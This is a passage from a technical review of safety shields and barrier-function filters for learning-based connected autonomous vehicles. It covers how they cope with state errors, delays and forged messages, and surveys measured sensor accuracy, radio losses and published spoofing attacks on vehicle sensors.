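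- Liu and colleagues' formula for training the critic takes later actions from the policy without the attack. The search therefore looks for the report that does most harm if all later reports are correct. A sequence of small errors that gradually leads a car into a trap could be worse.

In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the search did not always find the maximum. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running fast within limits. Without robust training, its average cost was about 66 under the supposed maximum-cost attack and about 121 under an attack designed to maximise reward. A true maximum-cost attack would have produced a cost at least as high as the other attack did. The gap can remain after training against the maximum-cost attack. A simulated drone trained this way had an average cost of 3.0 under that attack and 13.5 under the reward-maximising one.

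The theorem is correct, but a test with this search does not prove that its premise holds. Passing the test is useful evidence because the attack is strong. To prove compliance, a researcher would need an upper bound on the cost over all allowed errors, and the bounds that Liu and colleagues derive are far too loose for that.

Liu and colleagues also train policies against the maximum-reward attack, which gives a weaker theoretical guarantee. If a policy is within budget under that attack, no allowed error can turn it into a tempting policy, one that earns more than the best permitted policy. But allowed errors may still put it over budget, for example by making a car brake late and crash without gaining any time, which raises the cost but not the reward. Even the stronger guarantee limits only the average cost over trips and does not cover errors larger than ε.

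### Shields that know the longest delay

The shields of Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a bound on the delay, counted in time steps, rather than on the error. The information may be old, but it has to be correct and arrive in order.

If the policy's action is unsafe in any of the states the traffic could be in now, the shield has to replace it even though the true state is unknown. Cano Córdoba and colleagues score the possible current states and choose the replacement with the best average score. The score is either a state's controllability or its distance from danger in steps. Distance takes much less computation and led to almost the same number of interventions. Every candidate replacement is already safe, so the choice affects only how often the shield has to step in again.

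The guarantee can fail if a message is older than the maximum delay. For example, the shield on the toy road of cells might allow for a delay of one step. The rear car has been driving at speed 4, and the last known gap is 15 cells. If that information is one step old, the gap is now 11 or 12, and the shield lets the car hold its speed. If it is two steps old and the front car has not moved, the gap is really 7. Braking now would just prevent a crash, but the car holds its speed, so the gap shrinks to 3 and a crash becomes unavoidable.

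A designer can choose a longer maximum delay. In their CARLA tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues computed shields for delays of up to 1.5 seconds. They also overestimated the cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking to cover differences between the game and the simulated motion.

### Shields that track the possible states

Sensor readings that are current but imprecise require a different kind of shield. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) keeps a list of all states consistent with the agent's observations and actions so far. After each action, it replaces every state on the list with the states that can follow it, then deletes those that the new observation rules out. The shield permits an action only if a safe way to continue exists for every list that could result.

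On the toy road, suppose a sensor measures the gap to within one cell. The rear car drives at speed 4 and the sensor reports 12, so the gap is 11, 12 or 13. Holding speed is safe in all three cases, and after the step the gap is between 7 and 10. The sensor now reports 7. A shield that used only this reading would have to allow for a gap of 6, 7 or 8, and it would find no safe action, because at a gap of 6 even full braking comes too late. A shield that also keeps track of which gaps were possible after the step can rule out 6, and braking is safe at both 7 and 8.

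Carr and colleagues prove that the probability of each state on the list does not matter. As with the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, the designer therefore needs to know only which movements are possible, and the model may include impossible ones if the only aim is to avoid unsafe states. A shield with only that aim can block every action, so Carr and colleagues also require that the agent can always reach its goal. This stronger guarantee requires a model with exactly the possible movements.

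A hard guarantee is generally impossible if the model omits a movement or a sensor error that can really happen. Suppose the true gap is 10 and the sensor, which should be accurate to one cell, reports 12. The shield lets the car hold its speed, and if the front car stands still, the gap shrinks to 6. The next reading is a correct 6, which allows 5, 6 or 7, but the program's list of possible gaps contains only 7 to 10. The program settles on 7, the only value that fits both, and permits braking, but the car hits the one in front. If the second reading had been 5, no state would have remained on the list, and the software could at least have detected that its model was wrong.

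The main practical limit is the number of possible lists, which can double with each additional state, so twenty positions allow about a million lists. Carr and colleagues note that practical methods exist even though the problem is very hard in the worst case. However, their theory covers finite sets of states, so traffic has to be divided into cells first.

### Weighting messages by trust

All these methods assume that the data are roughly right. A forged message can describe a car that does not exist. Ahmad and colleagues consider this problem at an intersection without traffic lights, where a roadside computer, the coordinator, collects the cars' messages and tells each car which others it has to watch. The coordinator also gives each car a trust score between 0 and 1:

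trust = R / (R + P + k)

R is the accumulated evidence in the car's favour, P is the accumulated evidence against it, and k is a constant. Evidence comes from checks, such as whether the reported motion is physically possible, and old evidence gradually loses weight. In the simulations, passing a check adds 0.6 to R, and failing one adds between 1 and 1,000 to P, depending on the check. Every car starts with a trust of zero. With k = 1, a car with R = 50 and P = 0 has a trust of 0.98, and one failure of the most serious kind lowers it to about 0.05.

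The coordinator goes through the cars ahead of a given car and adds each to that car's watch list until it reaches one with high trust, at least 0.9 in the simulations. If car 3 is directly ahead of car 4 but has low trust, car 4 must also keep its distance from car 1. A forged car therefore cannot keep a real one off the list unless the forged car has earned high trust.

Second, the score can reduce the decay rate in the barrier condition. In the running example with exact data, the filter commands −1.33 m/s² behind a fully trusted car, −1.67 at a trust of 0.5 and −2 at a trust of zero. At zero trust, h may not fall at all, however large the gap, so the car would have to brake at 2 m/s² even from 100 metres away. If h is already negative, low trust reduces the required braking. At h = −2, full trust requires −3.33 m/s² and zero trust only −2, because at zero trust the condition no longer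 makes the car restore its distance.

The guarantee requires an honest coordinator, but not an honest majority of vehicles. A hacked coordinator could leave a real car off the watch list, and the only protection left would be the car's own sensors. Errors and false data must also stay within ε, so Ahmad and colleagues assume that every car has a detector for larger falsifications. They also assume that an attacker can invent only a limited number of cars and does not try to crash its own car into others.

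Forged cars can also cause a traffic jam, because real cars wait for them. Ahmad and colleagues let a car overtake or ignore a suspected fake only if its own sensors detect nothing there. They prove that this protects real cars that the coordinator has wrongly classified as fake, but the proof assumes that the sensors detect every real car. In simulations with an imperfect object detector, a small share of runs still ended in a collision.

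### Robustness to other kinds of uncertainty

Some methods described as robust or uncertainty-aware do not deal with state errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors in the model instead. For each transition, its shield needs only a range that contains the true probability, and a program can estimate that range from recorded data with a chosen level of confidence. If other drivers run a red light in between 1% and 3% of cases, the shield plans for the rate in that range that is worst for safety. With the chosen confidence, every policy used with the shield then keeps the probability of a violation below a set limit.

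The method requires the policy to divide the permitted risk among the possible next states in advance. In Heck and colleagues' fork example, with a limit of 50%, the policy would have to assign all its risk to the left branch before the fork. The shield could then allow a crash on the left and block one on the right. But the shield uses a simplified version of the true state, such as one with positions rounded to a grid, and the proof assumes that this version is always correct. A car that the sensors place 3 metres too far away could be assigned to the wrong cell, and wider ranges for the probabilities would not correct that.

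*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strictness of a barrier function to the policy's uncertainty. The method trains several critics and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ and how widely each critic's predicted outcomes vary. The filter intervenes more strongly when uncertainty is high, which helps in situations that were rare in training. This does not reliably detect state errors, because a wrong position can look ordinary. For example, a gap of 28.5 metres might be measured as 31.5. Neither gap is more unusual than the other in training, so the critics' predictions may differ little even for an action that is unsafe at the true distance.

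## Driving simulations that supply the exact state

Driving studies seldom include such allowances for error. Researchers train and test vehicles in a simulator, which can provide every position and speed exactly, and they design the safety check assuming that the car's data are accurate. Between 2020 and November 2026 the checks became much stronger, but researchers kept this assumption. Some simulated cars still collided, so the results also include failures that state errors did not cause.

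### A limit on cost, with and without a shield

Wen, Duan and colleagues applied constrained training to self-driving cars in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020). Zhang, Han and colleagues cite that work in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios* (2022) and object that a limit on total cost does not express every safety requirement of a physical vehicle. Their own method keeps such a limit, using Lagrange multipliers, and adds a shield that checks each action.

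They tested the combination in CARLA, in situations where another driver does something dangerous. At an intersection, three CAVs have to avoid a car that runs a red light. On a motorway, three CAVs drive behind a car that suddenly brakes hard, with one other unconnected vehicle nearby. A harder motorway test has ten vehicles in dense traffic, five of them CAVs. The table gives the share of test runs without a collision:

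| Scenario | Cost limit only | Cost limit and shield | Cost limit and shield, no radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 20% | 94% | 44% |
| Motorway, 5 vehicles | 2% | 90% | not tested |
| Motorway, 10 vehicles | 0% | 78% | 48% |

The cars without a shield did badly, partly because their limit was so weak. It requires the discounted sum of a car's distances to the nearest vehicle, with a discount factor of 0.9, to be at least 10. If the distances are in metres, a car that stays 1 metre from its neighbour for ever reaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are about 3.5 metres apart, centre to centre, so a car meets the limit after four steps of ordinary driving. The experiment does not show how well a strict limit would have worked.

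At each step, the policy has seven possible actions: keep the current speed, change lane to the left or right, brake, or accelerate within one of three throttle ranges. The shield tries to solve the barrier function's optimisation problem for every action and removes those for which it finds no solution. The policy then samples from the rest. If no actions remain, the car makes an emergency stop. The barrier requires a following distance equal to the sum of a reaction distance, a fixed buffer, and the difference between the two cars' braking distances. For a car driving at 20 m/s behind one driving at 10 m/s, that difference is 18.75 metres if both can brake at 8 m/s².

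Even so, 6% to 22% of the runs with shield and radio ended in a collision. Zhang and colleagues do not break these failures down. The brakes may have contributed, because the dangerous car on the motorway uses 90 to 100% of the simulator's brake range, whereas the CAVs' ordinary brake action reaches only 50%. If a car ahead stopped suddenly, the cars behind it could have only the emergency stop left, which no proof covers.

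The cars in the table process their data with a neural network that links vehicles to their neighbours and roads and compares successive moments. With the same shield, cars using a simpler network avoided collisions in 86% of the intersection runs, compared with 94% for those in the table. The test percentages are all even numbers, which would fit 50 runs per test. If so, the two networks differ by four runs. The gap between shielded and unshielded cars is far too large to be due to chance.

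Without radio, the CAVs have no data on the car that runs the red light until it comes into view, and the share of runs without a collision at the intersection falls from 94% to 44%. This drop measures the harm from missing data. Wrong data could do a different kind of harm, because the shield would approve actions based on an incorrect position for another car. Zhang and colleagues left noisy and erroneous shared observations to future work, and Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues took up the problem a year later with their robust barrier functions.

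### Learning to change lanes on a shared motorway

*A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Safe and Efficient Behavior Planning*, by Han, Zhou and colleagues, covers longer trips in ordinary motorway traffic. Each CAV's policy decides whether to keep its lane or change to the left or right, and a separate controller turns that decision into steering and acceleration. When the policy steered the cars directly, they zigzagged.

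A safe action mapping sits between the policy and the controller. If the barrier function's optimisation problem has a solution for the chosen manoeuvre, the car carries it out. Otherwise the program tries the other two manoeuvres, starting with the one that has the higher expected return. If all three fail, the car makes an emergency stop and the policy receives a large penalty. Xu and colleagues pointed out that this shield's guarantee assumes the optimisation always has a solution.

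The problem also contains a heavily penalised slack variable ζ, which relaxes the barrier condition. The check can therefore reject a manoeuvre only if ζ is capped. The proof assumes a cap Z and shows that the barrier value h never drops below −Z/η, where η is the fraction of the safety margin that a car may use up per step. With Z = 0.2 metres and η = 0.1, two cars could come up to 2 metres closer than the intended safe distance.

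The proof allows for bounded noise in the car's motion, such as a gust of wind that pushes it off its predicted path, but the calculation assumes that the car's data are accurate. It also treats h as a function of the car's own state with fixed coefficients, which leaves out the movement of other vehicles during the step. This errs on the safe side for a car in front, which can only move away, but not for a car approaching from behind in the target lane.

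To let many cars learn at once, Han and colleagues restrict what each car's critic has to know. Their truncated critic takes in only the vehicles within κ hops, where one hop is a direct radio link. The proof assumes that a car's next state depends only on the states and actions of its direct neighbours, and those neighbours choose their actions from their own neighbours' states. A distant car's influence therefore travels at most two hops per step, and a car more than κ hops away has no effect for about κ/2 steps. Rewards that far ahead are heavily discounted, so the error of the truncated critic is at most

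r_max / (1 − γ) · γ^(κ/2)

where r_max is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the total return cannot exceed 10. The bound is 9 for two hops and falls below 1 only at 44 hops, so the theorem says little about a short radio range. The measured loss was much smaller. Cars with the truncated critic drove 6.0% slower on average than cars whose critic received the states and actions of all vehicles, and they scored 3.9% lower on comfort.

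The safety tests simulated a three-lane motorway in CARLA and compared the shielded cars with MADDPG, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm that relies on a collision penalty instead of a shield. In the densest traffic, MADDPG carried out about 243,000 unsafe actions per episode, and the shielded cars carried out none. This result largely follows from the design, since the mapping blocks any action the check classifies as unsafe. The distances between successive vehicles are better evidence. The smallest was 18.5 metres, exactly the required minimum, but the published record covers only the first 500 steps of one episode that can last 40,000.

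In another test, two stationary vehicles block the left lane just behind a bend. Without shared data, cars queue behind them, but a car that receives detections from a vehicle ahead moves to the middle lane before it enters the bend.

Han and colleagues assume that all CAVs share their states and actions with each other. The cars' detections come from trained neural networks, which the researchers made 3.5 times faster with a small loss of accuracy, so some of the data about other traffic must have been imperfect. The safety proof does not account for these errors, and the researchers leave state uncertainty from communication and sensors to future work.

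### A time gap of half a second

*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, by Hegde and Bouroche of Trinity College Dublin, studies merging from a motorway ramp. Their shield requires a time gap of 0.5 seconds to the car in front, so the required distance grows with speed instead of staying at a fixed value such as 18.5 metres. At 28 m/s, it is 14 metres. A small extra buffer allows for the increase in required distance while the car accelerates. With a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², for example, the buffer would be about 10 centimetres.

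The program solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest speed correction that keeps the time gap. A separate rule lets the car start a lane change only if the barrier condition holds for both the car ahead and the car behind in the target lane. The program repeats this check during the manoeuvre, and if the condition fails, the car steers back to its original lane.

Hegde and Bouroche assume that a car's own sensors provide accurate state estimates and that vehicles share their states without delay or packet loss. They say the second assumption avoids unknown behaviour by other vehicles that the shield cannot handle. They also assume that every vehicle is a connected autonomous vehicle.

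In 100 test episodes with two to eight vehicles, the shielded cars had no crashes. The same learning method without a shield averaged 6.3 crashes in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. The shielded cars were slightly faster on average in light traffic (28.4 m/s against 27.7) and slightly slower in moderate traffic (26.5 m/s against 27.3). During training, the time gap never fell below half a second. The researchers left out denser traffic because it might not offer enough opportunities for safe lane changes, so the tests did not include the merges that would be hardest for the shield.

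The half-second gap leaves little room for old data. If the car in front brakes and the car behind brakes equally hard half a second later, the car behind uses up the entire gap. That half second has to cover any delay in the radio or the sensors as well as the time the car's software and brakes need to respond.

### A check that extends to a standstill

All three of these shields check only the next moment. The filter that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, the backup-horizon barrier function, accepts an action only if every vehicle could still brake to a stop afterwards without touching another vehicle or the edge of its lane. It works as follows:

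1. Every vehicle broadcasts its position, heading, speed, steering angle, route and dimensions.
2. Each vehicle predicts, for itself and for its neighbours, a braking plan: full braking while steering along the middle of the route. At 50 km/h and 6 m/s², the values in the simulation, a car stops after about 2.3 seconds and 16 metres, so the prediction covers 26 steps of 0.1 seconds.
3. The program calculates the smallest clearance along these predicted paths and subtracts the required clearance. The result is the backup value B. If B is not negative, all vehicles could start braking now and none would come too close to another.
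4. It then predicts what happens if the vehicle first carries out the policy's action for one step and brakes after that. The action passes if the new backup value is at least (1 − λ)·B, where λ is the decay rate.
5. If the action fails, an optimisation looks for the closest action that passes. The program verifies the candidate against the original conditions and corrects it up to three times. If none passes, the vehicle follows the braking plan.

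Suppose a car drives at 12 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 14 metres ahead. It needs 12 metres to stop, and the required clearance is 10 centimetres, so the backup value B is 1.9 metres. With λ = 0.5, B must be at least 0.95 metres at the next step. If the car held its speed for that step, it would cover 1.2 metres and B would fall to 0.7 metres, so the filter makes the car brake at about 1.25 m/s². A one-step filter with the same decay rate would not intervene until the gap was about 2.5 metres, far too late to stop.

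The filter always has a safe action available, because the braking plan passes the check. If the plan is safe now and the vehicle brakes for one step, the rest of the plan is still safe at the next step. Any other action that passes the check also leaves a safe braking plan for the next step, because the check requires one. This guarantee does not depend on the policy, so a badly trained policy behind the filter is slower than a good one but just as safe.

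The proof assumes that the vehicles move exactly as a simplified model predicts, that each one enters the road while a collision is still avoidable, and that all of them share their states and routes over reliable, delay-free V2X. The simulation matches the model because it moves the vehicles with the same equations and time step as the filter's prediction. Except in a comparison with human drivers, it also places new vehicles only where a collision is avoidable. Tests under these conditions are useful for finding programming mistakes and comparing filters, but they cannot show how the filter copes with a real car that brakes later than the model predicts.

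### Collisions with perfect data

To compare filters, Xu and colleagues took ten policies from an early stage of training, because those policies drove fast and collided often. They tested each filter on simulated copies of two real roads in Aachen, a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on each road, for a total of 60 runs per filter. The last column of the table shows how often a vehicle had to switch to the braking plan per 1,000 vehicle-steps, where one vehicle-step is one vehicle driving for 0.1 seconds.

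| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the braking plan stopped being safe | Switches to the braking plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Five one-step filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Braking plan with a fixed prediction length | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Braking plan replaces any action that fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Backup-horizon filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

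Cars collided under all five one-step filters, even though the filters had the exact state throughout. Every collision followed a step in which the optimisation had no solution. The filters had to relax their conditions in 18 to 59% of all steps. The researchers had tuned every filter for safety first and speed second, so a poor choice of decay rate is unlikely to explain the collisions.

Tests of two variants of the new filter showed that the short horizon caused the collisions, not rough geometry. One variant kept the exact outlines of vehicles and lanes but checked only one step ahead, and had 0.61 collisions per kilometre. The other checked the whole braking plan but replaced the vehicles' rectangles with slightly larger rounded shapes, and had none.

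State error is therefore not the only reason a car with a barrier function can be unsafe. Most of the collisions under one-step filters were with lane edges, and errors in data about other vehicles do not directly cause those. Adding an allowance for state errors would not fix these filters either, because the allowance is a fixed distance, while braking distance grows with the square of the speed. In the example of the car at 12 m/s, a 3-metre allowance would make the one-step filter intervene at a gap of 5.5 metres instead of 2.5, but the car needs 12 metres to brake.

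In these tests, one central computer was as safe as separate filters in each car, but it needed 81 milliseconds per step, compared with 13 for the separate filters. With 20 or more vehicles, it took longer than the 100 milliseconds between steps. The separate filters stayed fast with up to 50 vehicles, because cars in dense traffic drive slowly and have to consider only the few neighbours they could reach before stopping.

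### Training with the filter

A filter that intervenes constantly gives a poor ride, so Xu and colleagues also used the braking plan to improve the policy. One method was a reward that penalises actions after which the plan is no longer safe. On the road layout used for training, ten policies trained with this reward had 0.05 collisions per kilometre without a filter. Policies trained with Xu and Alrifaee's earlier one-step barrier reward had 0.71, only slightly fewer than the 0.86 for policies trained with the common reward based on time to collision.

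On the road layout not used in training, policies trained with the braking-plan reward had 0.59 collisions per kilometre. Those trained with the one-step reward had 1.61, which was worse than with the common reward. Without a filter, a policy that is nearly free of collisions on the layout it trained on can collide more than ten times as often on a new one, even though its data are exact on both.

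The other way is to keep training the policy with the filter on and penalise it whenever the filter changes its action. The researchers did this with the ten collision-prone policies. There were no collisions during this training in any of 20 runs, compared with 2.29 per kilometre during the same training with the common reward and no filter. When tested afterwards without a filter, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89. The share of their actions that the filter changed also fell, from 13.7% to 6.1%.

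These gains are large, but the training teaches the policy to drive close to limits that the filter calculates from exact data. It penalises only actions that the filter changes, so a policy that keeps 2 metres from its neighbour earns no more for safety than one that keeps half a metre, as long as the filter accepts both. The training does not reward keeping extra distance in case the data are wrong.

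### Driving closer than people do

The last test in the November 2026 paper compares the filtered policies with human drivers. From drone recordings of the Aachen roundabout, Xu and colleagues selected the periods with only cars and vans on the road. In these periods, 1,264 human-driven vehicles covered 115 kilometres. In the simulation, a CAV replaced each vehicle, entered at the recorded time with the recorded position and speed, and followed the same route. Each CAV knew the routes of the others.

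The CAVs completed the trip in a median of 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for human drivers, and had no collisions. They stopped before entering the roundabout in 2.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% for human drivers. About 90% of the time saved came before entry, and both groups took about equally long once inside. The CAVs' ride was rougher, with about four times as much jerk, because neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk.

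Human drivers and CAVs differ mainly in the gaps they accept. The researchers measured how many seconds away the next circulating vehicle was when another vehicle approached the ring. Human drivers entered first in half of the cases when the circulating vehicle was 3.89 seconds away, compared with 1.39 seconds for CAVs. In one example, a CAV entered so close in front of another that the second braked from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The human driver in that situation had waited more than five seconds.

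Some of the time saved comes from ignoring the right of way, rather than from better information. Human drivers at this roundabout give way to circulating vehicles, as the rule requires, but the filter does not include that rule and allows every entry it can prove safe. A CAV with exact data that also gave way would save less time. Xu and colleagues credit part of the gain to connectivity, because a CAV has data on where the circulating vehicle is going, while a human driver has to guess.

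The small gaps depend on accurate positions. At 8.8 m/s, the 1.39-second gap that the CAVs accept is about 12 metres, and the 3.89-second gap that people want is about 34 metres. A 3-metre position error shifts the estimated arrival time by about a third of a second, which is a quarter of the CAVs' gap and less than a tenth of people's. Entering at a small gap also relies on the circulating car braking if necessary, and it may not brake in time if it has not received the entering car's message.

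The 10-centimetre clearance between vehicles leaves even less room for error. A car at 10 m/s covers that distance in a hundredth of a second. If each car's broadcast position could be wrong by up to 1 metre, the filter would have to keep at least 2.1 metres between the reported outlines of two cars to guarantee 10 centimetres between the real ones. That would rule out many of the roundabout entries that save time.

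A filter could not guarantee the 2-centimetre clearance from the lane edges if the car's measured position across the lane could be wrong by 1 metre. A car 2 metres wide has 75 centimetres on each side when centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, so even a centred reading would not show that the car is inside its lane. A filter that allowed for the error would find no safe action, even on an empty road.

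## Sensor errors, radio losses and attacks measured on real vehicles

The size of the error in a real car's data depends on the source. A radar measures the distance to the car ahead to within a few tens of centimetres. A position received by radio comes from the sender's satellite receiver and is often more than a metre off.

### Satellite positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from several satellites. The US government's GPS information service puts the typical accuracy of a smartphone under open sky at about 4.9 metres. A car can be more accurate because it has room for a larger antenna and can combine the satellite position with readings from its wheels and motion sensors.

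Satellite positioning errors can reach tens of metres between tall buildings. The buildings block the signals from some satellites, and signals from others bounce off a façade before they reach the car. If the reflection makes a signal's path 30 metres longer, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by 30 metres, and the calculated position can end up in the next street. Averaging over time helps little, because a car waiting at a traffic light keeps receiving the same reflection.

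The effect of positioning errors depends on the task. Williams, Darian and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Positioning Uncertainty on Connected and Automated Vehicle Applications*, simulated two V2X applications, neither of which steers the car. One, which helps cars approach traffic lights economically, tolerated errors of up to 20 metres. The other, which issues warnings, performed significantly worse even with errors below 5 metres.

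### The accuracy that V2V messages require

In the United States, SAE's *On-Board System Requirements for V2V Safety Communications* (2026), the standard J2945/1, specifies how V2V equipment in light vehicles must perform. GPS World's *Connected vehicles*, an article from about 2017, gives the minimum requirements at that time. Under open sky, the horizontal position had to be accurate to 1.5 metres and the height to 3 metres, both at one standard deviation, meaning about 68% of readings are at least that good. The clock had to be accurate to a millisecond. Inside GNSS reports the same 1.5-metre figure from NHTSA's work on its V2V rule. US lanes are at least about 3 metres wide, so a position with an error of less than half that width usually falls in the right lane.

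If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in all directions, having 68% of readings within 1.5 metres of the true position corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 metre along the road and 1 metre across it. A car in the middle of a 3-metre lane then reports a position outside its lane about 13% of the time, and only one reading in 200 is within 10 centimetres of the true position.

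The calculated distance between two cars contains the position errors of both. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the combined error is about 1.4 metres, and one reading in 60 overstates the distance by more than 3 metres. Neighbouring receivers share some errors, such as those from atmospheric delays, and these cancel in the calculation. Errors from signals reflected off buildings differ between cars and do not cancel.

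A car that cannot meet the accuracy requirement has to stop sending safety messages. As GPS World points out, it may therefore disappear from its neighbours' data in a street between tall buildings. The article also raises the question of how a car can reliably detect that its own position estimate has become too inaccurate.

Each safety message also includes the sender's estimate of its own position error. A robust barrier function needs an error bound, and this estimate is an obvious candidate. But the requirements that GPS World describes do not specify how accurate the estimate must be. A sender whose reported position is off by 4 metres could report an error of 1 metre, and the receiver's filter would then use a bound that is too small.

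A car that steers itself needs to know its position much more accurately. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) start from a permitted failure rate of one in 100 million hours, which is similar to the rates in aviation and rail. They calculate the required accuracy from the dimensions of US roads and vehicles. On motorways, the error across the lane has to stay below 20 centimetres in 95% of cases. On local streets, the limit is 10 centimetres across and along the lane.

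Self-driving cars get close to such figures by matching camera or lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) to a detailed map. A car that broadcast its map-matched position would give its neighbours much more accurate position data than the V2V requirement guarantees, but a receiver cannot count on this from every sender.

### Distances and speeds from the car's own sensors

For the car directly ahead, onboard sensors are more accurate than radio messages. According to their data sheets, Velodyne's VLP-16 lidar is accurate to about 3 centimetres, and Continental's ARS 408 radar to 10 centimetres at short range and 40 at long range. The radar also measures relative speed directly, to within about 0.03 m/s. These figures are for raw measurements of a clear target. The software still has to decide which points belong to a vehicle and where its bumper is.

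Cameras do not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from the image. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a camera-only detector that its developers tested on nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore. Its average error was about 0.58 metres in position and 0.38 m/s in speed. These averages include only objects that the detector placed within 2 metres of their true position. A vehicle that it missed, or placed 3 metres away, lowers a separate detection score instead.

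Errors of this size hardly matter for the car-following filter with the 5-metre buffer. A gap that appears 0.58 metres too long lowers the smallest possible value of h by 0.58, and a speed error of 0.38 m/s lowers it by another 0.38 at a decay rate of 1 per second, which leaves more than 4 metres of the buffer. But with a required clearance of 10 centimetres, the position error alone could cause a collision.

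Fixed cameras also have difficulty following vehicles. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a network of 276 cameras on 34-metre poles along 4.2 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) used its recordings in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* and found that the average recorded trajectory was only 311 metres long, because bridges and the joins between cameras had split single vehicles' paths into several pieces. At that length, a car that drove the whole stretch would appear as about 22 different vehicles, one after another. Jang and colleagues also allowed for errors of up to 10 metres in their calculated distances between vehicles.

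The test cars could not read their acceleration from the onboard network, so the software estimated it from the change in speed between readings 0.1 seconds apart and averaged the last four estimates. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, a single estimate can be wrong by up to 2 m/s². Averaging four reduces the maximum error to 0.5 m/s², but the result describes the acceleration about 0.2 seconds earlier.

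### Late and lost messages

*Light commodity devices for building vehicular ad hoc networks* (2025) reports message delays between two moving cars that communicated through ordinary phones, tablets and laptops instead of V2X radios. With the cars 25 metres apart, messages took 10 milliseconds on average from a phone to a laptop and about 116 milliseconds from one phone to another. The delay did not always increase with distance or message size, and in some tests no message arrived.

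At 15 m/s a car covers 1.7 metres in 116 milliseconds. The receiver can correct for this movement if the message includes the time of measurement and the sender's speed. The remaining error is then only a few centimetres, even if the sender brakes suddenly. Software that treats the message as current places the sender 1.7 metres from its true position.

The time between messages adds to the delay. US safety messages go out ten times a second, but under the European standard the interval depends on how the car moves. A car sends a new message once it has moved 4 metres, turned 4 degrees or changed speed by 0.5 m/s, or after one second at the latest. At a constant 50 km/h, that is about one message every 0.3 seconds. For this reason, *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026), which simulates radio messages for recorded traffic, measures both the interval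 between messages sent and the interval between messages received.

Engineers usually describe a radio link by the share of messages that arrive. In *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026), for example, the range of a radio is the longest distance at which more than 95% of messages get through. This share can be misleading for safety because it doesn't show whether losses come in long runs. If losses were independent and only half of the messages arrived, the chance of losing ten in a row would be about one in a thousand. In the earlier example of a car that relied on radio alone, a crash became unavoidable after 2.2 seconds of silence, or 22 consecutive losses, which under the same assumptions would have a probability of about one in four million.

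Real losses are not independent, because a lorry or building that blocks one message also blocks the next. The 2026 study of the 6G sidelink therefore also measures the probability that two vehicles receive nothing from each other during a whole observation window. This figure is more relevant to a barrier filter, which can tolerate many scattered losses, while a single long gap may be enough to cause a crash.

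Traffic density and obstruction both reduce message delivery. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026) simulates cars sending messages to a roadside unit at a city intersection, in traffic graded from A (free flow) to F (breakdown). With a clear line of sight, more than 90% of messages arrived in grade A traffic. From grade D onwards, delivery was below 90% at every distance. Without a line of sight, the weak signal was the main problem at every traffic grade.

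Radio helps connected cars most when a building hides the other car and in dense traffic, where gaps are short, but the simulated links were weakest in both situations. These links were to a fixed roadside unit, so the percentages may not apply to messages between cars.

### Attacks

Noise and delay are accidental, but an attacker can choose the error. Researchers have shown this for each of the main data sources.

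- **Satellite positions.** The company Regulus Cyber, which sells protection against such attacks, reported a test on a Tesla Model 3 in 2019. False satellite signals made the car slow down and leave the motorway about three miles before its exit. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, attacked positioning software that also uses lidar and motion sensors. On six recorded drives, they moved the calculated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the wrong lane in at least 91%. The sensor recordings were real, but the researchers added the false signals in software.
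- **Lidar.** Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, made detection software report a vehicle that did not exist in about 75% of attempts. In simulation, the false vehicle made a car stop abruptly from 43 km/h. A later attack hides real objects. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues removed at least 90% of the laser points from a real obstacle in 92.7% of attempts.
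- **V2V messages.** Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied traffic lights that adjust to messages from cars. In simulation, false messages from a single vehicle increased the total delay at an intersection by up to 68%.
- **Cooperative perception.** Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Perception*, let one car send false sensor data to others. In simulated traffic, the receiving cars detected vehicles that did not exist or missed real ones in more than 86% of attempts. The researchers also reproduced the attack with real cars.

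These success rates come from attempts by skilled researchers, often with detailed knowledge of the target software, so they do not indicate how often such attacks happen on roads. The attacks show that a car can receive a false position much further from the truth than ordinary noise would cause, and that an attacker can aim the error in the most harmful direction. A robust filter's error bound offers no protection if an attack removes an obstacle from the data altogether.

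### What a signature proves

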